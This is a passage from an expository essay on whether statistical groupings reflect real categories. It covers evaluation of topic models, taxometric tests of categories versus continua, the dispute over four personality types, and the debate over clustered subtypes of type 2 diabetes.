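NPMI = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] / −log P(a, b)

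P(a) is the proportion of short stretches of text, usually ten words long, that contain the word a, and P(a, b) is the proportion that contain both a and b. If each word appears in 1 per cent of the stretches and both appear in 0.1 per cent, the pair's score is log 10 / log 1,000, or 1/3. A pair scores 0 if its words appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they always appear together. A topic's score combines the scores of all pairs of its top words.

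A 2014 study found that NPMI agreed fairly well with human judgments of older topic models. Researchers then used it to evaluate newer models based on neural networks. Hoyle and colleagues reviewed forty papers that each proposed such a model and claimed more coherent topics, and found that none included a systematic evaluation by people.

They then compared LDA with two neural models, with at least 15 people judging each topic they tested. One of the neural models scored clearly highest on NPMI. People were slightly better at finding intruders in that model's topics, but they rated LDA's topics higher. Hoyle and colleagues also drew random sets of 50 topics and checked how often a score differed significantly between two sets when people's judgments did not. These false positives made up about a fifth of the significant differences found with the best score, and at least 31 per cent of those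 found with NPMI.

One reason is that NPMI favours obscure topics. A list of stock-market abbreviations ("otc", "qtr", "9mo", "nyse") scored 0.56, but people rated it only 1.6 out of 3 on average. A topic about city government, with "mayor", "governor" and "officials", scored 0.09, and everyone found the intruder. Words can be closely related without often appearing within ten words of each other. Neural models may also start with information about which words occur together, so they can produce high-scoring lists that explain little about the documents.

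### Language models as judges

A good word list doesn't show that the model has assigned the right documents to the topic. *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2025) tested this by copying how researchers code texts by hand. A person reads seven documents and 15 keywords from a topic and writes a label for it. The person then rates and ranks seven other documents by how well they fit the label. If the topic is good, these judgments should agree with the share of each document that the model assigned to the topic.

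Classical LDA did at least as well as a newer neural model and a method that clusters document embeddings. NPMI had essentially no relationship with people's rankings of the topics. But people also disagreed with one another about how well documents fitted LDA topics. Their agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.71 for Wikipedia articles but only 0.31 for summaries of US congressional bills. It was 0.80 for clusters built from Wikipedia's own categories, so the task itself was clear enough.

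Language models did the same tasks, and the best were statistically indistinguishable from a single human annotator. GPT-4o had a 65 per cent chance of matching or beating a randomly chosen person at rating the bills, while a small Llama model had a 30 per cent chance. A language model is therefore a much better substitute for people than NPMI is. But it replaces only one person, and Hoyle and colleagues point out that disagreement among several people is a strong sign of a bad topic.

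Others use language models to compare topic models directly. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) gives GPT-4.1 a document and the topics that two models assigned to it, and asks which set describes it better. *Bridging the Evaluation Gap* (2025) combines language-model scores for coherence, repetition, diversity and the match between topics and documents. Unlike NPMI, language models can evaluate topics against whole documents. But they may share biases with the language models used in many new topic models, which would make their agreement with those topic models weaker evidence than it seems.

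Most of these tests provide something like convergent evidence. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) adds a discriminant test, in which people see a set of words and decide whether it came from one topic or a mixture of two. If they can't tell, the model may have split one subject into two topics.

### Changes between runs

LDA can produce different topics from the same documents. *What is Wrong with Topic Modeling?* (2016) fitted 40 topics to posts from Stack Overflow, a site for programmers' questions, then repeated the process with the posts in a different order. For 25 of the 40 topics, at most five of the top nine words were also in the top nine of the closest match from the second run, and the "Python Programming" topic kept only three.

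The number of top words compared also affects how stable a topic model looks. *Stability of Topic Modeling via Matrix Factorization* (2017) compared 100 runs of LDA with seven topics on a news collection. The average difference between the runs' top words was 0.47 with ten words per topic and 0.23 with 100. Some of the apparent instability therefore comes from words moving in and out of a short list.

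Some topics are much more stable than others. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, ran LDA ten times on Wikipedia articles with different settings. A topic with "storm", "tropical" and "hurricane" came back nearly unchanged each time. In a neural model, the same topic drifted towards technical terms such as "extratropical" and "dvorak". None of 35 recent papers proposing neural topic models had compared models on stability. A common remedy for instability, described in *Improving Reliability of Latent Dirichlet Allocation by Assessing Its Stability* (2020), is to run LDA many times and keep the run most similar to the others.

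This finds a typical run, but that run's topics may be wrong. Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Repeatability is not recovery*, generated artificial documents from ten known topics, using five kinds of topic. For each kind, they made 50 collections of 1,000 documents and fitted LDA to each collection 50 times. The runs generally resembled one another more than they resembled the true topics. The exceptions came from the easiest data, in which no two topics shared a word, and even there only the top words matched well. LDA can therefore repeat the same mistake across runs, much as Thurstone's trapezoids would yield a size factor every time.

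The number of topics is just as hard to settle. In the artificial data, stability usually gave some indication of the true number, ten, but coherence pointed to fewer topics when the true ones overlapped. Merging two related topics can still produce a sensible word list. Magsarjav and colleagues also tried between 13 and 28 topics on online posts from 20 newsgroups. The top words were most stable at about 20 topics, the full word probabilities were most stable at 13, the lowest number tried, and coherence was highest somewhere above 20. The number of newsgroups is itself only a reference point, since one newsgroup can discuss several subjects.

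### Topics as tools for reading

Many social scientists accept all this and use topic models anyway. Grimmer and Stewart (2013) gave the standard justification in *Text as Data*. They argued that every statistical model of language is wrong, so researchers should judge a model by whether it helps with a particular task, and validate it again for each new use. On this view, there is no true number of topics, and the right number to use depends on the task.

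Topic models work well for finding things to read. Suppose a historian uses a topic about harvests to pick out 200 letters from an archive of 50,000. If 60 of them turn out to be about something else, the historian can put them aside. Another model might divide the archive differently and be just as useful, whether or not either model's topics existed before the analysis.

Unstable topics may not be a problem if the researcher only wants to know which documents are alike. *The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025) notes that two models can have different topics but arrange the documents identically.

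The justification is weaker when the historian claims that few letters mention harvests, because reading the 200 letters can't show how many letters about harvests the topic missed. To estimate that, someone has to read a random sample of the whole archive. Researchers often use topics this way. In a 2022 review of studies from outside computer science, Hoyle and colleagues found that 94 per cent used topics to discover categories for people to interpret, and 64 per cent also used the topic shares to code individual texts.

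Causal claims need still more evidence. Hoyle and colleagues give the example of researchers who want to know whether donations change what politicians talk about. They might find that the share of a legislator's speech assigned to a "healthcare" topic rises after a gift from a drug company. But the topic's words could also support the label "medical research". If the legislator has started to praise drug research without saying more than before about patients' access to doctors, the topic share correctly summarizes the words, but the conclusion about healthcare is wrong. Checking the words for coherence wouldn't reveal this error.

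Topic shares are also hard to treat as causes, for example when researchers ask whether talking about healthcare wins votes. A politician can raise the healthcare share by proposing a new hospital, attacking a rival's plan or just using the word "patient" more often, and voters may react differently to each. The shares also add up to one, so raising the healthcare share lowers the share of at least one other topic. The effect therefore depends on how the share changes, as it does with socioeconomic status.

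For these uses, healthcare has to be a real subject that politicians take up or drop, and the topic's share has to track how much they discuss it, even if LDA's account of how people choose words is false. Researchers can check whether the share tracks the subject by having people code a random sample of speeches without seeing the model's results. They should also rerun the model from a new random start to see whether the estimated effect remains. If the effect appears in only some runs, the topic's usefulness for reading the speeches doesn't support the estimate.

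### Sparse autoencoders as topic models

Since 2025, some researchers have treated SAEs as topic models. Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, start from a version of LDA for embeddings, in which a document's embedding is a mixture of continuous components instead of a bag of words. They show that the SAE's training objective follows from finding the most probable components under this model. They conclude that features are themes in the data rather than directions that researchers should expect to use for steering.

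The derivation gives anyone who believes the topic model a reason to train an SAE, but it doesn't show that the topic model is true of a network's activations. It also doesn't rule out that a theme could also affect what the network does, which only an intervention can test.

Girrbach and Akata also built a tool that trains an SAE once to learn many small "topic atoms", describes each atom by the words that go with it in a given collection, and merges the atoms into as many topics as the analyst wants. It produced more coherent topics than strong competing methods on both text and images, and they used it to trace changing themes in Japanese woodblock prints. An analyst can go from 20 topics to 200 without retraining, but still has to decide which number suits the task.

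## Testing whether a construct is a category or a continuum

A historian can choose whatever number of topics is useful for sorting an archive, but a psychiatrist can't decide by convenience whether depression is a condition that people either have or lack. If depression is a taxon, meaning a real category, some people belong to it and others don't, even if no test identifies every member. If it is a region of a continuum, people have to choose where to draw the line between ill and well, as they do between normal and high blood pressure. The answer also affects where to look for causes, because a taxon is likely to have one specific cause, such as a single gene, while a continuum usually results from many small causes that add up.

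Clustering can't show whether a construct is a category or a continuum, because it returns clusters even when the data vary smoothly. The clusters that medical researchers present as subtypes of diabetes or depression may therefore not be distinct categories, and SAE features may likewise divide a smooth range of activations into pieces. Mixture models look more promising than k-means, because an analyst can compare how well one group fits the data with how well two or more groups do.

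### Groups found in a single population

In 2003 Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran tested this comparison on growth mixture models, which group people by how their scores change over time. They simulated people from a single population whose scores were skewed, with a longer tail on one side. Models with several groups could fit these data better than the true one-group model.

This happens because the usual mixture model fits the distribution with bell curves. A bell curve is symmetrical, so a single one can't fit a long right tail. Two can fit it fairly well, with a tall, narrow curve for most people and a low, wide one for the tail. If the scores are incomes, the analyst may name the second group "high earners", though it reflects only the shape of the distribution.

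Guerra-Peña, García-Batista and colleagues (2020), in *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models*, point out that researchers use mixture models both to find real subgroups and to approximate oddly shaped distributions, and choose the number of components with the same fit statistics for both purposes. Collecting more data can make them more likely to mistake an oddly shaped distribution for a set of real subgroups, because smaller departures from a bell curve are detectable in a large sample.

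Guerra-Peña and colleagues followed Bauer and Curran in simulating data from a single group, with samples of 50 to 3,200 people, but fitted mixtures whose components need not be normal. Only the model that allowed both skew and heavy tails kept the rate of wrongly preferring two groups below 5 per cent in all conditions. This is an improvement, but the number of groups found now depends on what shape the analyst thinks a single group can have. A component flexible enough to cover a long tail could also cover a small, separate group.

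### Meehl's taxometric method

Paul Meehl, Cronbach's co-author on construct validity, thought that a taxon underlies schizotypy, a vulnerability to schizophrenia whose signs include magical beliefs, odd perceptions and social withdrawal. To test the idea, he and his colleagues developed taxometric methods, which check for a pattern that a taxon should produce and a continuum should not.

One of these methods, MAXCOV, uses the covariance of two indicators, which is the average product of their deviations from their means. It needs at least three indicators:

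1. Order everyone by their score on one indicator, such as magical beliefs, and divide them into slices.
2. Within each slice, compute the covariance of the other two, here odd perceptions and withdrawal.
3. Plot the covariances in order and look for a peak.

Suppose that members of the taxon score on average 4 points higher than non-members on odd perceptions and 3 points higher on withdrawal, and that the two scores are unrelated within each group. A slice with only non-members then has a covariance of zero. In a slice that is half members, the average member is 2 points above the slice's mean on perceptions and 1.5 above on withdrawal, and the average non-member is below by the same amounts. The product is 3 for both groups, so the covariance is 3. In general, if a proportion p of a slice are members,

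cov(y, z) = p cov<sub>m</sub> + (1 − p) cov<sub>n</sub> + p(1 − p)D<sub>y</sub>D<sub>z</sub>

Here cov<sub>m</sub> and cov<sub>n</sub> are the covariances among members and among non-members, both zero in this example. D<sub>y</sub> = 4 and D<sub>z</sub> = 3 are the differences between the groups' means. The term p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so the covariance peaks where there are equal numbers of members and non-members. Here are invented results for 1,000 people.

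| Magical beliefs score | People | Members | p | Covariance of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 300 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 4–6 | 300 | 15 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| 7–9 | 200 | 40 | 0.20 | 1.92 |
| 10–12 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 13–15 | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.08 |

A real researcher sees only the scores, the number of people and the covariances, and has to estimate p from them. If p is one half at the peak, where the covariance is 3.00, then D<sub>y</sub>D<sub>z</sub> is four times 3.00, or 12. In the slice from 7 to 9, the covariance is 1.92, so p(1 − p) is 1.92/12, or 0.16, and p is either 0.2 or 0.8. The researcher takes 0.2 because this slice is below the peak. The same calculation for every slice gives a total of about 198 members. The researcher can then repeat the process with people ordered by withdrawal instead, and check whether the estimated size of the taxon is roughly the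 same.

If the construct is a continuum, the plot has no peak. Suppose three standardized tests each have a loading of 0.7 on one factor, and the factor and test scores all follow a bell curve. Among people with the same score on the first test, the factor still has 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, of its variance. The covariance of the other two tests is therefore 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.51, or about 0.25, at every score on the first test, so the plot is flat.

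A companion method, MAMBAC, needs only two indicators. The researcher orders people by one indicator, splits them at many points, and each time subtracts the average of the other indicator below the cut from the average above it. Suppose a fifth of the people belong to a taxon, the first indicator separates members from non-members perfectly, and members average 4 points more on the second. The difference peaks at 4 at the true boundary, compared with 1.6 at a cut through the middle and 3.6 at a cut that isolates the top tenth. With a continuum, the difference is smallest in the middle. If two tests with normally distributed scores correlate at 0.5, the difference is 0.8 standard deviations at the median and 1.1 at a cut that isolates the top or bottom 5 per cent.

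### Simulated comparison data

Meehl wanted several procedures with different mathematics to agree before anyone announced a taxon. But *Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) notes that researchers usually judged the plots by eye, which is unreliable when scores are skewed. On a questionnaire about odd perceptions, most people score close to zero. In the low slices, nearly everyone also scores close to zero on the other indicators, so those indicators barely covary. Answers vary more in the high slices, so the covariance rises towards the right of the plot even when the construct is a continuum. A rare taxon produces a similar rise, because its members make up half of a slice only at the very top. Skewed scores can therefore lead someone reading a MAXCOV plot to mistake a continuum for a rare taxon, just as they can distort the results of mixture models.

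In 2007 John Ruscio and colleagues proposed a remedy. The researcher simulates two batches of data with the same distributions and correlations as the real data, one batch from a taxon and the other from a continuum, and draws the same plots for all of them. The comparison curve fit index (CCFI) then measures which batch the real plot resembles more:

CCFI = d<sub>dim</sub> / (d<sub>dim</sub> + d<sub>tax</sub>)

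The comparison curve fit index (CCFI) is the real curve's typical distance from the dimensional simulations, divided by the sum of its typical distances from the dimensional and taxonic simulations. If those distances are 0.02 and 0.06, the index is 0.02/0.08, or 0.25. Values below 0.45 favour a continuum, values above 0.55 favour a taxon, or category, and researchers treat values in between as ambiguous. The method extends parallel analysis by comparing the data with two simulated alternatives instead of one null model. In a 2010 test on simulated data of the kind common in psychology, the average CCFI from several procedures was correct 99.4 per cent of the time.

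### The disappearing taxa

The early results seemed to support Meehl. Several groups replicated the schizotypy taxon, and nine of the first ten taxometric studies of personality found a type, although most psychologists had assumed that personality varies continuously.

Haslam, Holland and Kuppens (2012), in *Categories versus dimensions in personality and psychopathology*, reviewed 177 articles with 311 findings, covering 533,377 participants. The original researchers reported a taxon in 38.9 per cent of the findings, but weaker studies reported taxa more often, and recent studies and those that used the CCFI less often. After adjusting for these differences, Haslam and colleagues estimated the true rate at 14 per cent.

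By 2020 there were 502 findings in 279 articles. Haslam and colleagues meta-analysed the 317 that had a CCFI and found that 76 per cent favoured a continuum, 17 per cent favoured a taxon and 8 per cent were ambiguous. Among the 185 findings without the index, 58 per cent favoured a taxon, and a large gap remained after controlling for the kind of construct. Since nearly all articles after 2010 use the CCFI, some of the gap could come from other improvements in research. However, CCFI values were unrelated to the year of publication, which suggests that the index accounts for most of the gap.

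The schizotypy results changed even more. 29 of 33 findings supported the taxon Meehl had proposed when the CCFI wasn't used, compared with only 1 of 11 when it was. The average estimate was 0.40, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.54, so the evidence leans towards a continuum without excluding a taxon.

Mental disorders were not significantly more categorical than normal differences between people, with an average CCFI of 0.42 compared with 0.36. The results did not clearly favour categories for any of the 17 kinds of construct in the meta-analysis. However, most findings for seven individual variables did favour categories, and different research groups had replicated those findings. One of the seven was biological sex, which serves as a check that the method can detect a category when there is one. The others were alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder,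 problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and pedophilia.

Haslam and colleagues call this evidence slender. Most of the seven candidates had only one replication, and the findings for pedophilia were split four to three. They also note that most of the candidates involve particular behaviours, such as drinking or gambling, and speculate that learning may push people into distinct groups. If so, a taxon need not have the single biological cause that Meehl expected for schizotypy.

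### Objections to taxometrics

Some critics suspect that the newer studies miss real categories that are rare. The median sample in the 2020 review had 964 people, so it would include about ten people with a disorder that affects 1 per cent of the population. Haslam and colleagues reply that if small samples were hiding taxa, studies with larger samples should have found more of them, but those studies got slightly more dimensional results. They also found that the average CCFI was similar in samples from clinics, where disorders are much more common, and samples from the community (0.401 and 0.410). This is a good answer for disorders that are common in clinics, but it can't exclude a subtype that is rare even among patients.

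The way researchers recruit people can also make a continuum look like a category. If a study combines hospital patients with healthy students and leaves out everyone in between, the scores will fall into two groups even if the condition is continuous. The 2020 review looked for this effect and found only a marginal increase in the CCFI, in studies that selected two subgroups from one sample and dropped the rest.

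A harder problem is that the CCFI compares only two models. Its 99.4 per cent accuracy comes from simulations in which one of the two was true. But a disorder could be a category whose members also vary in severity, or there could be three groups instead of two. In a network model, symptoms that strongly reinforce one another can hold a person in one of two states, ill or well, without any underlying category of vulnerable people. In such cases the index still gives a number, which may favour either model. Haslam and colleagues accept that other methods can also provide evidence and that latent structure shouldn't be the only basis for classifying disorders. Doctors treat high blood pressure above a threshold because treatment helps, even if the patients above it don't form a distinct category.

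They conclude that researchers should assume a continuum in personality and mental illness unless there is good evidence for a taxon. That seems right as a default, but it rests on broad groups of constructs, and many of the more than a hundred specific constructs in the articles have very few findings each. Researchers continue to add new constructs, as in *On the structure of psychoeducational constructs* (2025), a taxometric analysis in educational psychology.

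### Four personality types

In 2018 Martin Gerlach, William Revelle and colleagues at Northwestern University reported four personality types, using Big Five questionnaires from more than 1.5 million people. Ones and Wiernik (2019), in *On “New” Personality Types*, describe the method. A mixture model produced 13 clusters by the usual criteria. Gerlach's team knew that clustering tends to invent groups, so they compared the density of people in each cluster with a null model, made by randomizing the data so that the five traits were independent. Only four clusters were dense enough to survive. These are their average scores, in standard deviations from the mean:

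- "Average" people are within 0.6 of the mean on all five traits.
- "Role models" are low on neuroticism (−0.70) and high on conscientiousness (0.78), agreeableness (0.62) and extraversion (0.52).
- "Reserved" people are low on openness (−0.77) and neuroticism (−0.54).
- "Self-centred" people are high on extraversion (0.70) and low on openness (−0.75), agreeableness (−0.56) and conscientiousness (−0.44).

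Two of the types were fairly consistent across all four data sets, and the other two appeared in three. But the centres of all four types are within one standard deviation of the mean on every trait, so the types overlap heavily. Ones and Wiernik argue that the types reflect the already known correlations among the five traits. If two bell-curve traits correlate at 0.3, about 30 per cent of people are above average on both, compared with 25 per cent if the traits were independent. More people are therefore above average on both traits than the null model predicts, even though there are no types.

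Jan-Philipp Freudenstein and colleagues (2019) reanalysed one of the data sets and could assign only 42 per cent of the people to any of the four types. According to Ulm University's *New “Matters Arising” in Nature Human Behaviour*, they advised practitioners to keep measuring personality on dimensions. In *Reply to: Four personality types may be neither robust nor exhaustive* (2019), Gerlach's team shared the concern about using the types in assessment too early, but maintained that the findings were valid and pointed out that Freudenstein and colleagues had agreed that the analysis revealed four meaningful types.

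The low percentage may be due to skewed distributions, which also misled growth mixture models. In *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types*, a commentary named after the paper it criticizes, Katahira, Kunisato and colleagues (2020) simulated two traits with a single-peaked, skewed distribution and no clusters. The best mixture model had seven components, three of which passed the Northwestern test as meaningful. Only 45.5 per cent of the simulated people belonged to one of the three, close to the 42 per cent in the real data, because the false clusters lay along the edge of the distribution, away from most people.

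Gerlach, Revelle and Amaral (2019), in *Reply to Katahira et al*, responding to an earlier version, agreed that skew can produce false clusters but denied that it explained theirs. They divided people into 32 groups, according to whether each person was above or below average on each of the five traits. They then drew artificial scores with the same skew as the real ones, but with the traits independent of one another. The three groups that matched the role model, reserved and self-centred types had far more real people than artificial ones. (The average type doesn't fall into any one group.)

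This shows that skew alone can't account for the crowding, but Katahira and colleagues say that false clusters require the traits to be related as well as skewed, and the comparison in the reply removed those relations. A better null model would have a single peak but keep the real data's skew and the relations between traits. They suggest that building one may require new statistical methods, and they say they haven't measured how much skew affected the original result. So we don't yet know whether the four clusters are distinct groups or parts of one irregular distribution.

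Gerlach claims less than the word "type" implies. He told Live Science's *Are These Four Personality Types for Real?* that the clusters are like lumps in pancake batter, with flour everywhere but a little more in some places. In his reply to Katahira, he also denies that everyone can or should be put into a type. So even if the lumps are real, nobody in this dispute has shown that they are taxa. An employer who replaced an applicant's five scores with the label "self-centred" would lose information, as Ones and Wiernik warn, because people in the same cluster differ a great deal on every trait.

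Other large studies disagree on the number of types. *Personality types revisited* lists several that support five clusters and others that support three, including one that found three in a German sample and four in an Australian one. Two of the four Northwestern profiles had not appeared in earlier research. Psychologists still use mixture models to group people. In 2026, *Personality Heterogeneity Shapes the Neural Organization of Conditioned Threat Learning* grouped participants by their Big Five scores, comparing models with one to six clusters and keeping the one with the best Bayesian information criterion. According to Guerra-Peña and colleagues, using this criterion can lead to too many groups when the scores do not follow a bell curve.

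## Clustered subtypes of type 2 diabetes

Doctors have a more practical reason than psychologists to look for types, because a patient's type might determine which drug to prescribe. People with diabetes have too much glucose in their blood. Insulin, a hormone made in the pancreas, normally lowers it. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin. Type 2 covers most other cases, and its patients vary widely. Some are lean and make too little insulin. Others are obese and make plenty, but their bodies respond weakly to it, a condition called insulin resistance.

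Ahlqvist, Storm and colleagues (2018), in *Novel subgroups of adult-onset diabetes and their association with outcomes*, tried to divide this broad category into more useful ones. They had data on 8,980 adults with newly diagnosed diabetes in Scania, a county in southern Sweden, and used six variables:

- antibodies that indicate an immune attack on the insulin-producing cells
- age at diagnosis
- body mass index (BMI)
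- HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the past two or three months
- an estimate of how much insulin the pancreas produces
- an estimate of insulin resistance

Ahlqvist and colleagues first used a clustering method that suggested five groups and put everyone with the antibodies in one of them. For the other patients, they rescaled the remaining five variables to have equal spread and ran k-means with k set to 4. They clustered men and women separately and got similar groups.

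| Subtype | Share of patients | Typical features |
|---|---|---|
| Severe autoimmune | 6.4% | Antibodies, early onset, little insulin |
| Severe insulin-deficient | 17.5% | Early onset, little insulin, high HbA1c, no antibodies |
| Severe insulin-resistant | 15.3% | High BMI and strong insulin resistance |
| Mild obesity-related | 21.6% | High BMI without strong insulin resistance |
| Mild age-related | 39.1% | Late onset, only modest abnormalities |

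Over about four years, insulin-resistant patients developed chronic kidney disease at 2.4 times the rate of age-related patients, after adjustment for age and sex. In an older group from the same county, followed for 11 years, insulin-resistant patients developed kidney failure at almost five times the rate of age-related patients. Early damage to the retina was most common in insulin-deficient patients, whose odds of it were 1.6 times those of age-related patients. The subtypes did not differ significantly in heart disease or stroke after the same adjustment. Ahlqvist and colleagues said they could not yet claim that the clusters had different causes, or that theirs was the best way to divide patients.

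### What the replications replicated

Misra, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *Precision subclassification of type 2 diabetes*, counted 22 studies that found the same four non-autoimmune subtypes, and 12 that reproduced links between subtypes and outcomes. Tanabe, Saito and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Associated with Risk of Diabetic Complications in Novel Cluster-Based Diabetes Subgroups*, ran a new cluster analysis of 1,255 patients in Japan and found five similar groups. *Subgroups of adult-onset diabetes*, a study of 541 patients in Ghana, also reproduced five groups, but 73 per cent of the patients were in the obesity-related one.

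This support is weaker than it sounds, because many of the studies could not have contradicted the original result. Mori, Herder and colleagues (2026), in *Type 2 diabetes subtypes for precision medicine*, explain that some researchers assigned each new patient to the nearest of the Swedish cluster centres, while others reran k-means but told it to find four clusters. Only researchers who let the number of clusters vary could discover that four was wrong. An earlier review found that 18 of 43 replication studies let the number vary, and that seven of those 18 arrived at the same four subtypes. Four of the 18 were not fair tests because they lacked the estimates of insulin production and resistance. Of the other 14, at most half found the original subtypes.

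The clusters also depend on the population and the variables used. *Phenotypic and genetic classification of diabetes* describes an Indian study that found an extra group with both insulin deficiency and insulin resistance, and a European study in which adding HDL cholesterol split the age-related group in two.

Two clusterings can also have similar centres but put the same patients in different subtypes. In *Disease progression and treatment response in data-driven subgroups of type 2 diabetes* (2019), Dennis, Shields and colleagues clustered patients from a drug trial and found groups similar enough to the Swedish ones to reuse their names. But when they assigned the same patients using the original Swedish centres, only 58 per cent ended up in the same subtype. Part of the mismatch may come from rescaling the variables in a trial that admitted a narrower range of patients.

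The centres could match even if there were no separate groups anywhere. In a blog post, *Magical clusters*, the statistician Darren Dahly simulated 1,000 people with two correlated variables and no groups, then fitted a mixture model whose components had to be round and equal in size. The model needed eight components to cover the long, slanted cloud of points, which a more flexible model could have covered with one.

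Mori and colleagues report that Aoki and colleagues did something similar for diabetes. Aoki's team simulated patients with realistic correlations between the clustering variables, such as −0.25 between HbA1c and age at onset, but without any groups. K-means still produced the four subtypes. The correlations came from a trial of people with heart disease who had had diabetes for almost nine years on average, so the simulated patients were unlike the newly diagnosed Swedes. The simulation can't show that real patients form no groups, but it is a suitable null model for the replications. It shows that the replications would probably have looked much the same without separate groups. If these variables are correlated in similar ways in Sweden, Japan and the United States, k-means will tend to put its centres in similar places.

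Ahlqvist and colleagues also found similar clusters when they resampled their data 2,000 times. As with topic models, however, a stable result can still be wrong.

### Borderline patients and changes of subtype

If patients vary continuously, many should be close to a boundary between clusters. Mori and colleagues give the example of two women diagnosed at 58, with the same HbA1c and the same estimates of insulin production and resistance. One has a BMI of 30.0 and the other 30.5. The first is closest to the centre of the Swedish age-related cluster, and the second to the centre of the obesity-related cluster. In a study of 859 German patients, the median certainty of assignment was 0.13, on a scale from 0 (complete uncertainty) to 1 (complete certainty).

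Patients also move between subtypes. *Risk of diabetes-associated diseases in subgroups of patients* (Zaharia, Strassburger and colleagues, 2019) classified 1,105 newly diagnosed Germans and reassessed 367 of them five years later. According to Mori and colleagues, almost a quarter had changed subtype. *Trajectories of clinical characteristics, complications and treatment choices in data-driven subgroups* (Li, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) found that subtypes stayed consistent over eight years with 59 to 72 per cent accuracy.

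The insulin-resistant subtype, which has the most distinctive kidney risk, is also the least stable. *Diverse combination of factors associated with the development of diabetic kidney disease* reports that, in a Japanese registry of 3,952 patients, only 31 per cent of insulin-resistant patients kept their subtype for about five years, compared with 95 per cent of age-related patients. Most of the insulin-resistant patients who changed subtype moved to the two mild groups.

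Successful treatment would produce some of this movement, since doctors try to lower both HbA1c and weight. A patient who loses 20 kilograms may leave the insulin-resistant cluster even if the original assignment was correct. Defenders can therefore say that the subtype describes the patient at diagnosis. But then a doctor who first sees someone ten years into the disease can't work out the subtype from current tests, and the label given at diagnosis may no longer describe what is wrong.

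### Comparing the subtypes with their own ingredients

Van Smeden, Harrell and Dahly objected to the subtypes in a 2018 letter to the journal. Their main point, as Harrell (2024) summarizes it in *The Burden of Demonstrating Statistical Validity of Clusters*, was that researchers who want to predict outcomes should model them directly from patients' characteristics. Dividing a continuous variable into groups discards information. Suppose a risk score rises linearly with a normally distributed variable that has mean 0 and variance 1. If we replace the variable with "high" or "low", split at the median, the two groups average 0.80 and −0.80. The label then explains 0.80², or 64 per cent, of the variance in the risk score, whereas the variable explains all of it.

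A cluster label is calculated from the clustering variables, so it can't contain information that they lack. With unlimited data and the right formula, adding the label to those variables would never improve a prediction. In practice, researchers use simple formulas, and a label can help if the outcome changes abruptly between groups and a straight line misses the change. A useful test is whether a cluster predicts some outcome better than a reasonable model of the variables it was made from, or at least improves that model's predictions. If it does neither, it may still be a convenient summary, but the predictions give no reason to believe in a separate group.

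Harrell proposes a version of this test in which the researcher predicts an outcome from each patient's cluster and the patient's distance to every cluster centre. If the clusters are compact groups, the distances should add little to the prediction beyond cluster membership.

Dennis and colleagues used data from ADOPT for the comparison, a trial that randomly assigned newly diagnosed patients to take metformin, a sulfonylurea or a thiazolidinedione. R² in the table is the proportion of variance explained. The C-statistic is the chance that a model correctly picks which of two patients develops the disease first, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

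| Outcome | Subtypes | Simple measures |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening of HbA1c after the first year (R²) | 0.08 | 0.09 (age at diagnosis) |
| Chronic kidney disease (C-statistic) | 0.58 | 0.90 (initial kidney function) |
| Response to metformin (R²) | 0.15 | 0.35 (age, sex, BMI, HbA1c) |
| Response to a sulfonylurea (R²) | 0.20 | 0.33 (same four) |
| Response to a thiazolidinedione (R²) | 0.17 | 0.32 (same four) |

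The kidney result looks the most impressive, but it comes from the least fair comparison. The clustering did not use kidney function, yet the outcome was kidney function falling below a threshold, which patients who start just above it will reach sooner. The result still raises a doubt about the original finding, because after adjusting for initial kidney function, Dennis and colleagues found no evidence that the subtypes differed in how soon kidney disease developed. The Swedish study had counted people whose kidneys were already impaired at their first test, so some of the extra risk in the insulin-resistant group may have been present at diagnosis.

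The drug results are a better test, because the simple model used only information that had gone into the clusters. But a high R² can come from predicting who will have high HbA1c on any drug, which doesn't help a doctor choose between drugs. So Dennis and colleagues took both sets of predictions to a second trial, RECORD, and compared patients who happened to get a drug predicted to suit them with patients who did not. With predictions from the subtypes, the first group's HbA1c was lower by 1.8 mmol/mol over three years. With the simple model, the difference was 3.9. (Diabetes starts at 48 mmol/mol.)

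Ahlqvist, Tuomi and Groop replied in *Clusters provide a better holistic view of type 2 diabetes* (2019) that the entry rules of these trials would have excluded 90 per cent of the insulin-deficient patients in the Swedish cohort and half of the insulin-resistant ones. This is a serious limitation because those subtypes matter most. But the same rules also narrowed the range of HbA1c available to the simple model, so the limitation affects both sides of the comparison.

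Later results mostly agree with Dennis and colleagues. In a Norwegian population study that Mori and colleagues cite, single risk factors such as HbA1c predicted complications at least as well as the subtypes did. Li and colleagues also found that the continuous variables usually fitted better than subtype membership, but adding membership improved several of their models. This improvement is some evidence for the subtypes, although a curved relationship between a variable and an outcome could also produce it.

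### Different mechanisms without separate groups

Ahlqvist and her co-authors also argue that the subtypes point to different causes. They compared the DNA of patients in each subtype with that of people without diabetes. A variant in the gene TCF7L2, long associated with type 2 diabetes, raised the odds of the insulin-deficient, obesity-related and age-related subtypes by 38 to 51 per cent, but was not associated with the insulin-resistant one. This was the only difference among the four subtypes that remained significant after correcting for 77 tests. A score combining many variants that affect insulin secretion was also unrelated to the insulin-resistant subtype.

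Zaharia and colleagues added evidence from measurements not used in the clustering. On scans, insulin-resistant patients had a median liver fat content of 19 per cent, compared with 7 per cent or less in every other group.

These findings make it hard to dismiss the subtypes as arbitrary, but continuous variation among patients could produce the same findings. The clustering puts patients with high insulin production in the insulin-resistant group. In the German patients described in *Recognising, quantifying and accounting for classification uncertainty in type 2 diabetes subtypes*, estimated insulin production was typically 187 in this group and between 47 and 102 in the other three. Genetic variants that reduce insulin production should be rarer among people selected for producing a lot of it, whatever cutoff the researcher chooses. Likewise, liver fat may rise steadily with insulin resistance.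 The genetic data are good evidence that patients develop high blood glucose in different ways, but they don't show that each patient develops it in only one way.

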